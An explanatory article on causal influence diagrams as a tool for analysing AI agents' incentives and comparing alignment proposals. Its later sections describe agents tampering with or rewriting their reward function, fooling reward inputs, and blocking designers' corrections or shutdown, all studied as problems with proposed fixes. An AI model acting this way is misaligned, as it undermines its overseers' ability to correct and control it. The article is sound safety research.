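# Comparing AI alignment proposals with causal influence diagrams

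## What a causal influence diagram shows about an agent's incentives

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph that represents an agent's decision problem. It shows what the agent decides, what it can observe when it decides, which quantities make up its score, and how its decision affects the rest of the world. Since 2019, researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, have used CIDs to represent their proposals for building and training such systems. One proposal rewards a system according to a learned model of human preferences, while another has two systems argue in front of a human judge. A common notation helps because the same concern applies across the proposals, which is that the easiest way for a system to get a high score may be to influence the people or machinery that produce the score. Researchers can check whether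 a given set-up allows this by following the arrows in its CID.

Causal influence diagrams descend from influence diagrams, which decision analysts developed to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the diagrams to predict what a machine learning system will do, on the assumption that it will decide well by the standard of its own objective. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions imperfect, but notes that they don't require knowing how the system works inside, only that it is capable enough to do what raises its score.

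### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, with no cycles. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. X is then a parent of Y, and every variable that can be reached from X by following the arrows forward is a descendant of X. The direction of the arrows matters when someone intervenes on a variable, setting it from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. Intervening on X can change only the descendants of X.

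*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a sprinkler and a lawn to illustrate the difference between observing something and changing it. The sprinkler runs half the time, and the grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler runs and 10% of the time when it does not. If someone sees healthy grass, the probability that the sprinkler is on rises to 90%, written $P(S=1 \mid H=1)=0.9$. If a gardener instead transplants healthy grass onto the lawn, the probability stays at 50%, written $P(S=1 \mid do(H=1))=0.5$, because the arrow runs from sprinkler to grass. The graph is needed to distinguish these two probabilities, since correlations alone do not show which way the arrow runs. An analysis of what an agent stands to gain by changing things needs the second probability.

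### Decisions, utilities and information links

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it is scored on, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent can observe when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is, but no arrow runs from activity to the recommendation because the system cannot measure activity. It must rely on a fitness tracker's step count, which activity influences.

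A policy is the agent's rule for turning observations into a decision. Let $D$ be the decision and $\mathbf{pa}_D$ the values of its parents (the observations). A policy $\pi$ gives each option $d$ a probability $\pi(d \mid \mathbf{pa}_D)$ given those values. Once the modeler has also specified numerically how the other nodes depend on their parents, a policy determines the probability of every possible outcome and therefore an expected utility, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on whether one can get an AI system to report what it knows, still uses the same nodes and the same reading of the arrows.

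The graph alone contains no numbers. It records which variables can affect which, and many different sets of numbers fit the same graph.

### Filling in the functions

Defining incentives requires more detail than probabilities provide, so Everitt and colleagues use a structural causal influence model (SCIM). A SCIM gives each node in the diagram its own background variable, which represents all the influences the modeler left out. These background variables are independent of one another, and each has a probability distribution over its values. Every node except the decision also gets a function that computes its value exactly from its parents and its background variable. The agent's policy supplies the function for the decision node. All the randomness is then in the background variables, so one can hold them fixed, change a single thing, and ask what would have happened to the same user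 on the same day.

Ordinary probabilities do not settle such questions, as a variant of Carey's lawn shows. Suppose that in one model nine lawns in ten need water and the tenth thrives only when dry. In a second model, eight in ten need water, one thrives with or without it, and one dies either way. In both, grass is healthy 90% of the time with the sprinkler on and 10% of the time with it off, so no experiment that switches sprinklers on and off can distinguish the models. But they differ on whether a healthy, watered lawn would have been healthy without water. In the first it never would have been, and in the second it would have been one time in nine. The definition of an incentive depends on a counterfactual question like this.

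### The instrumental control incentive

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a recommender system that chooses which posts $D$ to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinion $O$, and both the posts and the opinion affect the number of clicks $U$, which is the system's utility. The designers want to know whether the system gains clicks by influencing the user's opinion. They cannot learn this just by comparing clicks under two choices of posts, because the posts also affect clicks directly.

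A nested counterfactual separates the two routes. Let $O_d$ be the opinion the user would have held after seeing other posts $d$. Then $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks if the user sees the posts the system actually chose but holds the opinion that $d$ would have produced. Changing the posts to $d$ therefore affects clicks only through opinion. In general, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that results if variable $X$ takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen $d$, while everything else follows the actual decision.

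There is an instrumental control incentive on X, in a situation $\mathbf{pa}_D$, if under every optimal policy $\pi^*$ the agent has some other option $d$ for which the expected difference between the two utilities is not zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D\,] \neq 0.$$

Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a more intuitive reading in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. They suppose that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If the copy that works through X affects utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. The incentive is called "instrumental" because controlling X is a means of getting utility.

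In a diagram with one decision, a simple graphical criterion goes with this definition. The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node and passes through X:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

The two directions of that "if and only if" differ in strength, as their proofs show. A missing path rules the incentive out for every choice of functions and probabilities. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, then $X$ takes the same value whatever the agent chooses, so $X_d = X$. If no path leads from $X$ to any utility node, then changing $X$ doesn't change utility. In either case $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ equals $\mathcal{U}$, and the difference is zero.

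If the path exists, Carey and colleagues prove that an incentive is possible by building a model that has one. Every variable can be 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all variables off the path stay at 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1, and forcing X to behave as though the agent had chosen 0 lowers utility from 1 to 0. There is therefore an incentive on X in this model. The proof needs to show only that some choice of numbers produces the incentive, and the numbers in the actual system may not. Nobody has shown how often they do. Carey lists this as an open question and thinks it might be answered with the kind of argument statisticians used to show that variables connected in a graph are almost always statistically dependent. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

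Another objection concerns the definition itself. The quantity $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ mixes two incompatible worlds, one in which the agent chose its actual posts and one in which it chose $d$. Carey reports the criticism that nobody can estimate such cross-world quantities without assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. This is a problem for measuring an incentive in a running system. It matters much less for ruling an incentive out, because the proof that a missing path means no incentive holds whatever the functions are, so the modeler only has to get the arrows right.

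### A delivery robot

A small example shows how an incentive differs from an effect. A delivery robot chooses between a fast route, which takes 10 minutes and makes noise of level 8, and a slow route, which takes 15 minutes and makes noise of level 2. Its operator scores it only on time, so its utility is minus the number of minutes. The diagram has arrows from route to arrival time, from route to noise, and from arrival time to utility, but none from noise to any other variable.

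The optimal policy is to take the fast route, which gives a utility of −10. If arrival time were what it would be on the slow route, and everything else stayed the same, utility would fall to −15, so there is an incentive on arrival time. If only noise were changed in this way, it would drop to 2, but the robot would still arrive in 10 minutes and utility would still be −10. So there is no incentive on noise, as the lack of a path from noise to utility already implied.

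The robot still makes noise of level 8 when it could have made noise of level 2. This noise is a side effect, which means the robot influences it but not as a means to higher utility, and instrumental control incentives do not cover side effects. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if an incentive on another variable leads to the same decisions. Here, a robot rewarded for noise would take the same route. The absence of an incentive on noise shows only that if somebody muffled the motor without slowing the robot down, the robot would lose nothing and would have no reason to interfere.

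Carey's thesis adds a separate concept for side effects, the impact incentive. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy pushes it further than some threshold from the value it would have under a baseline policy. With the slow route as the baseline, the robot's noise is 6 above the baseline value, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 6. The result depends heavily on the baseline, and with the fast route as the baseline, the impact on noise is zero. The criterion is correspondingly looser, requiring only that the variable and some utility node both descend from the decision, even if no path leads from the variable to the utility node.

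Suppose the operator responds to complaints by penalizing noise with weight $w$, so that utility is $-\text{minutes} - w \times \text{noise}$. The diagram now has an arrow from noise to utility, which completes a path from the choice of route to utility through noise. The fast route scores $-10-8w$ and the slow one $-15-2w$, so the slow route becomes optimal once $w$ exceeds 5/6.

| Weight on noise | Optimal route | Utility | Utility if noise alone came from the other route | Incentive on noise |
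|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fast | −10 | −10 | no |
| 0.5 | fast | −14 | −11 | yes |
| 1 | slow | −17 | −23 | yes |

With a weight of 1, the robot is quiet because it scores higher that way, so its incentive on noise is one the operator wanted. Whether an instrumental control incentive is a defect depends on which variable it concerns. With a weight of 0.5, the robot still has an incentive on noise, because the definition requires only that the two utilities differ, and the noise lowers its score. But it makes just as much noise as before, since the five minutes it saves are worth more than the penalty. The path in the diagram shows that noise can affect the robot's score, but whether the street gets quieter depends on the size of the penalty and the value of the time saved.

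### Value of control, response incentives and intention

Two other concepts use the same framework. A variable has value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by setting it freely, whether or not the agent actually can. The agent has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the agent's decision in some circumstances.

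Suppose the robot receives a live traffic report, and heavy traffic can make the fast route slower than the other. Traffic then has value of control, because an empty road would improve the score. It also has a response incentive, because the best policy switches routes when the report changes. It has no instrumental control incentive, because the robot cannot affect traffic. Earlier work had defined incentives by value of control alone. Carey and colleagues object that this overstates what shapes an agent's behavior, because a chess program would always count as having an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even with no way to bring that about. In a safety analysis, a response incentive is often desirable, as when a system must respond to a shutdown button.

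The instrumental control incentive is also close to intention, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formalizes. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other policy would have been just as good had the outcome been guaranteed. If arrival in 10 minutes were certain on either route, the slow route would be just as good for the robot, so it intends the early arrival. If noise of level 8 were certain on either route, the fast route would still be better, so it does not intend the noise. The two definitions can disagree in particular cases, but the same directed path is the condition for both.

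### Several decisions and several agents

The path criterion applies to one agent making one decision. Real systems make many decisions, and there are two standard ways to apply the criterion to them.

One approach is to analyze a single decision, fix the policies for the others, which are usually later, and treat those decisions as chance nodes that follow known rules. *MONA* (2025) does this for each action to analyze a training method that scores each action on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. At each action, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, trained to collect reward over a whole sequence of steps, has an instrumental control incentive on the next state and on every later state and reward. A MONA agent has one only on the next state and on the immediate reward and approval for that action, because its diagram has no path from the action through later states to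 anything the agent is scored on.

An agent's incentives at one step can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a lock with two dials that opens only when both are set to 9. If the policy for the first dial sets it to 9, the agent has an incentive regarding the second dial, because its position determines whether the lock opens. If the policy sets the first dial to 8, the lock stays shut regardless and the incentive disappears. A diagram can still rule out an incentive. Carey shows that if the path is missing once the other decisions have become chance nodes, no policy for those decisions, good or bad, can create the incentive.

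The alternative is to treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision made at the start. This avoids having to guess at later behavior. But Everitt and colleagues note in their post that this makes it impossible to tell which of the agent's decisions an incentive belongs to, and that the method works only when there is a single agent.

When there are several agents, each with its own utility nodes, "optimal policy" has no fixed meaning, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. Suppose a resident decides each morning whether to lock a gate on the robot's fast route, which makes that route take 20 minutes. The robot is scored only on minutes and can't see the gate before it sets off. The resident wants to lock the gate only if the robot is coming that way. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the gate is locked, the robot should take the slow route, but then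 the resident should leave the gate open, and the robot should switch back to the fast route. To say what either will do, the modeler needs an equilibrium, which is a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Here the resident must lock the gate at random half the time, so that both routes average 15 minutes, and the robot must also randomize between its routes.

The one-agent criterion can also miss the robot's influence on the gate. No arrow leads from the robot's route to the gate, since the resident acts first. But if the resident knows the robot's policy, a robot that takes the fast route rarely enough will find the gate open every morning and average less than 15 minutes. Its policy affects the gate even though its decision does not. Later diagrams show this influence by giving policies their own nodes, called mechanism nodes. Carey expects that assuming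 equilibrium will rule out some incentives that a one-agent diagram allows, and that strategic responses will create others that it excludes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which extends CIDs to several agents as causal games, says the existing criteria cover only one agent and one decision. It calls extending them an important next step because many proposals for safe AI involve more than one agent.

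## How the comparison of safety proposals developed

The comparison grew out of two papers that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released in 2019. In February, Everitt and colleagues set out a theory of incentives for diagrams with a single decision. In June, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) used the same notation to draw the main proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at a wide range of cognitive tasks.

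Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg wrote the June paper to make the proposals easier to compare. Each proposal came with its own concepts and assumptions. Reward modeling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, both try to teach an agent what a person wants, but the key differences between them were hard to identify from the original papers.

### What the 2019 paper compared

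Everitt and colleagues compared frameworks, which are ways of building, training or situating an AI system, described above the level of a particular algorithm. For example, rewarding an agent according to a learned model of human preferences is a framework, whereas the procedure that updates the agent's neural network is an implementation detail. The researchers accepted that such details affect what a real system does, but left them out because they wanted to find patterns that would hold for increasingly intelligent systems within the same framework.

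They divided the frameworks into two families. One is based on Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. An MDP runs in steps. At step $i$ the environment is in a state $S_i$ and the agent chooses an action $A_i$. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state $S_{i+1}$, and a reward function gives the reward $R_i$ for being in state $S_i$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so an agent that knows both functions and sees the current state gains nothing by remembering earlier ones. In the CID, the same four arrows repeat at every step:

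$$S_i \to A_i, \qquad S_i \to S_{i+1}, \qquad A_i \to S_{i+1}, \qquad S_i \to R_i.$$

The first arrow is an information link. The other diagrams in this family modify this basic structure. For instance, if the agent does not know how the environment works, an extra node represents the unknown part of the transition function. The agent then also needs information links from past states, because they are evidence about that unknown part.

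The other family consists of question-answering systems. "Question" is meant broadly here, so a picture can be the question and its label the answer. Everitt and colleagues saw some safety advantages in these systems, which do not act directly on the world or plan far ahead.

| Family | Set-up | Basic idea |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | Ordinary reinforcement learning | A fixed function rewards the agent |
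| MDP | Modifiable reward function | The agent's actions can change the function that rewards it |
| MDP | Current-reward-function optimization | The agent judges predicted futures by the reward function it has now |
| MDP | Reward modeling | A model trained on human feedback rewards the agent |
| MDP | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | A human and an agent pursue the same reward, which only the human knows |
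| Question-answering | Supervised learning | The system's answer cannot affect the label that determines its score |
| Question-answering | Self-fulfilling prophecies | The answer can change the outcome it predicts |
| Question-answering | Counterfactual oracle | The score depends on what would have happened if nobody had read the answer |
| Question-answering | Debate | Two systems argue, and the one that convinces the user gets the reward |
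| Question-answering | Supervised iterated distillation and amplification | The system learns from answers that a user pieces together with help from weaker systems |
| Question-answering | Comprehensive AI services | Many narrow services, each with its own short-term goal, use one another's outputs |

Ordinary reinforcement learning is a baseline. Two other rows are problems, each listed before the proposal meant to fix it. Current-reward-function optimization is meant to fix the problem of a modifiable reward function, and the counterfactual oracle is meant to fix self-fulfilling prophecies.

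### How the authors read the diagrams

A causal influence diagram needs a utility node, so its author must decide what the system is trying to achieve. Everitt and colleagues adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, treating a system as an agent pursuing its reward if that predicted its behavior well, whether or not anything inside the system corresponded to the reward. A system that has finished training may never receive a reward again, but they expected it to keep acting as if it were maximizing its training reward. They did not test this assumption experimentally in the paper.

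They also listed cases that the stance handles badly. It is of little use for studying an agent's limited reasoning ability or inputs that an attacker designed to make a system fail. It also fits comprehensive AI services poorly. Eric Drexler, who proposed that framework, argues that the main safety concern comes from large collections of services rather than a single agent. One can draw each service as an agent, but the collection does not naturally have a single decision-maker or goal.

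In the June paper, Everitt and colleagues mostly infer incentives informally from the arrows. In the diagram for self-fulfilling prophecies, a path runs from the system's answer to the state of the world and on to its reward. They conclude from this path that the system has the incentive and the ability to influence the world, and that a counterfactual oracle removes the incentive by breaking the path. They treat the modifiable reward function similarly. For reward modeling, debate, amplification and AI services, they explain the arrows but derive no incentive to manipulate anyone. Their main conclusion about reward modeling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is that the human's preferences affect the reward directly in the cooperative version, but only through the feedback data in reward modeling.

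### The formal criteria

The February paper proved graphical criteria for concepts other than the instrumental control incentive. An agent has an "observation incentive" for a variable if learning its value before deciding would raise the best expected utility the agent can achieve. "Intervention incentive" was the paper's name for value of control. Its criterion is a directed path from the variable to a utility node, after removing the information links that cannot help the agent. The criterion does not require a path from the decision to the variable. The calorie recommender therefore has an intervention incentive on the fitness tracker's firmware, even though no calorie recommendation can change the firmware, because better firmware would give it more accurate step counts.

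In January 2020, Carey and colleagues raised the same objection to observation incentives as to value of control. For example, a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair would still have an observation incentive for the altitude, despite being unable to respond to it. They replaced both concepts with the response incentive and the "control incentive", now called the instrumental control incentive.

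The older intervention incentive can still be useful when a diagram is incomplete. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues gave the example of Super Mario, where the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to raise its reward without finishing the game. A modeler who did not know about the bug might draw no arrow from the agent's moves to the code that computes the reward. The newer criterion would then rule out an incentive to control that code, while the older one would still mark it as something the agent would benefit from controlling, and so as something to protect.

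In February 2021, Everitt and colleagues merged the two earlier papers, proved criteria for all four concepts and renamed three of them. The 2021 blog post *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, applies the concepts to a single-step MDP. The agent sees the state $S_1$, takes an action, and receives a reward $R_2$ that depends on the new state $S_2$.

| Name since 2021 | Earlier name | Question | Variables in the one-step MDP |
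|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observation incentive | Would the agent gain by knowing it before deciding? | $S_1$ |
| Value of control | Intervention incentive | Would the agent gain by setting it? | $S_1, S_2, R_2$ |
| Response incentive | Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to it? | $S_1$ |
| Instrumental control incentive | Control incentive | Can the agent's decision change its utility through it? | $S_2, R_2$ |

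The instrumental control incentive on $S_2$ is one the designer wants, since changing the state is how the agent does its task.

The criterion for instrumental control incentives came after the 2019 diagrams, so applying it to them is a new derivation, even where the result agrees with what the June paper inferred from the arrows. Most of the 2019 diagrams contain several decisions or several agents, so the analyst must also first make an assumption about the other policies. The February paper had promised a second part on multiple decisions and agents, but Everitt and Carey's group still listed this as future work in 2021.

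### From comparing proposals to defining agency

In the acknowledgements of his thesis, Carey recalls discussing causal models with Everitt in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at the University of Oxford. In late 2020 they founded the Causal Incentives Working Group with other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. According to FHI, the group's first four papers covered the incentive criteria, the effect of user interventions on different learning algorithms, games with several agents, and reward tampering.

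The reward tampering paper also compared proposals, but its scope was narrower than that of the 2019 comparison. According to the progress report, the paper's main finding was that several remedies for reward tampering, developed without formal causal analysis, all work by cutting causal links to remove the undesirable incentive. The group also released PyCID, a Python library that computes optimal policies and checks the graphical criteria. By then other research groups were also using CIDs, for example to study whether an unambitious agent would try to escape confinement.

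The group's 2021 list of next steps included clarifying what decision and utility nodes mean. Whoever draws a CID must already know which part of a system is the agent, what it decides and what it is trying to achieve. CIDs also leave important words, such as "manipulation", undefined. An incentive to influence someone's opinion need not be an incentive to manipulate them, since good teachers also influence opinions.

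The group increasingly worked on these definitions. In a talk in August 2022, Everitt covered causal definitions of agents, side effects and preference manipulation, as well as incentives. The next year the group published a sequence of introductory posts. In the first, *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues hope for a theory of agency that could explain when a language model becomes an agent, or how people lose control over their own decisions. They argue that intention, harm, manipulation and deception all depend on causal ideas. A July 2023 tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, listed 13 members of the group.

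The Causal Incentives Working Group's list of papers shows the same change. *Discovering Agents* (2023) gives a causal test for whether a system contains an agent. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) defines deception and illustrates the definition with experiments on reinforcement learning agents and language models. The 2024 paper on intention connects the concept to testable behavior in language models.

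Carey's thesis of June 2024 also examines safety proposals, but it starts by specifying what safe shutdown requires rather than by drawing each proposal and asking what it rewards. He proves that an AI system will not harm its human overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. He then examines which algorithms meet these conditions and finds that every existing proposal sometimes falls short of the desired behavior. The work is theoretical, and Carey discusses its limitations at length.

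### Comparisons and other uses since 2019

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison. The forum post that shared the June paper, also called *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, included a question to readers about which other frameworks would be worth drawing. The working group's list, which runs to 2024, contains no second edition. It marks the February 2019 and January 2020 papers as superseded by the 2021 criteria, but not the June comparison. The closest later work is a 2023 post, *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, which uses CIDs to examine several proposed solutions to one problem, systems scoring well without doing the intended task.

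Papers from 2025 and 2026 tend to use causal influence diagrams for a single purpose. *MONA* uses them to compare one new training method with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its diagram also shows that an agent trained with the new method can still gain approval by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. *MONA* then tests the training method in three experimental environments, which the 2019 paper did not do for any of its proposals.

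Other recent papers use the diagrams for purposes that have little to do with comparing designs. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) puts a CID in the prompt of a language-model agent to help it act safely. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend the underlying models so that economists can join small models into larger ones and put explicit limits on what an agent may choose. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, calls the 2021 approach "descriptive" because it shows which incentives a system already has. Su instead aims to create incentives by making an AI agent's computing budget and permissions depend on its verified performance.

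Most comparisons of safety proposals are in prose. In the best-known early example, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks four questions about each proposal:

- Outer alignment: would we like a system that really pursued the training objective?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a system that pursues it?
- Training competitiveness: could a leading developer afford to train the system this way without losing its lead?
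- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the work people want from advanced AI?

Hubinger's list and the 2019 one both include debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, in which earlier AI systems help people give feedback to later ones. But a CID bears mainly on outer alignment. Drawing one means taking the intentional stance and treating the system as already pursuing its reward, which assumes an answer to the inner alignment question. A CID also leaves out cost and usefulness. In one of Hubinger's examples, an agent rewarded in training for following human instructions may come to accept human correction, or it may follow instructions only because it expects this to help it acquire resources. The reward is the same in both cases, so a diagram of the training set-up would not show the difference.

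Two readers can draw different conclusions about a system's incentives from the same prose description. With a diagram, they can at least trace the disagreement to a particular arrow.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a more recent prose comparison, examines how proposals work in combination by checking seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail. If all the techniques failed under the same conditions, using several at once would give a developer no added protection. CIDs could help with part of this analysis by showing whether two techniques leave open the same path from a system's decision to its score.

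## Reinforcement learning when the reward function can be changed

Many of the diagrams in the 2019 comparison start from ordinary reinforcement learning, which assumes that the agent's actions cannot change its reward function. If they could, the agent could get more reward by rewriting the function than by doing the task.

### The baseline diagrams

With three time steps, the basic MDP diagram includes these two paths from the first action to a reward:

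$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2, \qquad A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

Both run through the state, as the designer intends.

When an agent does not know its environment, the diagram needs the extra node $\Theta^T$ for the unknown part of the transition function. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues also add a node $\Theta^R$ for the unknown part of the reward function, with arrows to the rewards. The diagram then needs information links from past rewards to the agent's actions. These links create a further path, $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, so an early action can be worth taking for the information it reveals. No arrow enters $\Theta^R$, so the agent can learn what the reward function is but cannot change it.

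Often the agent cannot see the whole state either. For example, a robot with a camera sees only what is in front of the lens. To represent this, the diagram includes an observation node $O_i$ for each state, and the information links come from observations and past rewards instead of from states. The hidden states can also include the unknown parameters, so one diagram can represent uncertainty about both the state and the parameters.

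### Making the reward function a variable

In practice the reward function is usually a program on a computer, and a capable agent may find a way to reach that computer. To allow for this, the diagram replaces the fixed $\Theta^R$ with a separate node $\Theta^R_t$ for the function in force at each step, so that $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$. An arrow from each action to the next step's function completes a new path:

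$$A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2.$$

The graphical criterion treats this path the same as the one through $S_2$. A modeler could even include the reward function in the state and recover the basic diagram, so the modeler has to specify separately which influence is illegitimate. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the conditions under which the user expects the function to match the intended task. Typically, the agent must not change the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the function. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. Avoiding an update therefore counts as tampering, as does rewriting the code.

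The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. Stepping on one special tile switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1, and stepping on another does the same for diamonds. Stepping on a tile that represents the user sets both rewards correctly. An ordinary agent that plans well sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

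Evidence of such behavior outside toy settings is limited. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models manipulated files that defined a reward function, but notes that training did not use those files.

### Scoring the future with the present function

Suppose an agent has ten steps and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on its intended task. Alternatively, it can spend the first step rewriting its reward function so that each of the other nine steps gives a reward of 5, whatever it does. An ordinary agent maximizes the total reward it will receive, so it rewrites the function to get 45 instead of 10. It would do the same for any rewritten reward above 10/9 per step.

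Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, concludes that no single reward function will make a reward-maximizing agent reliably corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown, across all environments like this one. Each of these environments has an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward, a shutdown action that yields zero reward from then on, and catastrophic states that the reward function mistakenly rewards.

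Current-reward-function optimization changes what the agent adds up. At step $k$ the agent simulates the states that each plan would lead to and scores them all with the function it has at that moment:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_k).$$

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code. In the diagram for the first action, the change replaces the arrows from $\Theta^R_2$ to $R_2$ and from $\Theta^R_3$ to $R_3$ with arrows from $\Theta^R_1$ to both rewards. The first action comes too late to influence $\Theta^R_1$, so the direct tampering path is gone.

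In the ten-step example, the agent predicts that it would idle after rewriting its reward function, since idling would then give as much reward as working. Its current function gives no reward for idling, so under that function the rewrite scores 0 and working scores 10, and the agent keeps working.

This protects the reward function but not its inputs. If the function scores observations, an agent can tape a picture of diamonds over its camera, and its current function will score the picture highly. One remedy is to score the agent's beliefs about the state instead of its observations, but this works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

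### The incentive to preserve the reward function

Even with the direct path gone, the agent's reward function still affects what it does later. The second action will serve whichever function is in force at the second step, which leaves a longer path:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3.$$

Here $R^1_3$ is the reward at step 3, calculated with the reward function from step 1. Everitt and colleagues draw the agent at each step as a separate agent because a change in the reward function can make the agent undo its own work, which they call time inconsistency. For example, an agent might push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again to make room for diamonds.

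The same path gives the agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose the designers notice that the reward function rewards the wrong task and plan to replace it after the first step. If the agent lets them, it earns 1 on the first step and then spends nine steps on a new task worth 0 under its current reward function. If it spends the first step blocking the replacement, it can spend the other nine on the old task and earn 9, so it blocks the replacement.

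An ordinary agent would accept this correction if the new task also gave a reward of 1 per step, because its total would be 10 if it accepted and only 9 if it blocked the correction. It would resist only if the new task gave less than 8/9 per step. So the change that stops an agent from tampering can also make the agent harder to correct.

Researchers proved versions of this result before the diagram existed. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard showed that an agent that judges changes by its present utility function will not modify that function, provided it makes only changes that strictly raise its expected utility. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues dropped that condition and showed that any changes an optimal agent of this kind makes are harmless by the standard of its original function. Their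 example is a chess program that discovers a command for setting its utility to 1 in every situation. An agent that scores the future with its future utility function uses the command, but one that scores it with its present function, and foresees how it would play afterwards, does not, because using it would lead to fewer wins.

The 2016 theorem measures success by the agent's original utility function, so it is reassuring only if that function is right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent will resist designers who want to fix a mistake. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

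An agent's incentive to preserve its reward function is useful when the function might be changed by accident. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that has an incentive to block physical processes that would corrupt its reward function. The agent also avoids building successors that would act differently because their reward functions differ from its own.

### Agents that consider the change and agents that ignore it

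Whether an agent resists correction depends on how it predicts its own later actions. Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering (TI stands for time inconsistency) if it predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has at that time. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions. This assumption is wrong whenever the function changes, but it removes the arrow from $\Theta^R_2$ to $A_2$ in the diagram of what the agent optimizes. No path then leads from $\Theta^R_2$ to any reward the agent is optimizing, so the agent has no incentive to change the reward function or to protect it.

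The table shows how each kind of agent scores the plans in the ten-step example. The last row adds a shortcut that gives a reward of 2 on the first step but damages the reward function so that it returns zero afterwards, leaving the agent idle.

| Plan | Ordinary agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for ten steps, with no change to the function | 10 | 10 | 10 |
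| Rewrite the function, then idle | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| Work and accept a correction after the first step | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Block the correction, then work | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Take the damaging shortcut | 2 | 2 | 11 |

The TI-ignoring agent scores the rewrite at 9 because it expects to go on working honestly afterwards. It still prefers ten steps of work and accepts the correction, but it takes the shortcut because it does not foresee that the damage will stop it from working. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

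In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent does not avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds. This outcome depends on the user standing right next to the agent's starting position. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to seek correction, so it might never receive any if the user stood in a far corner.

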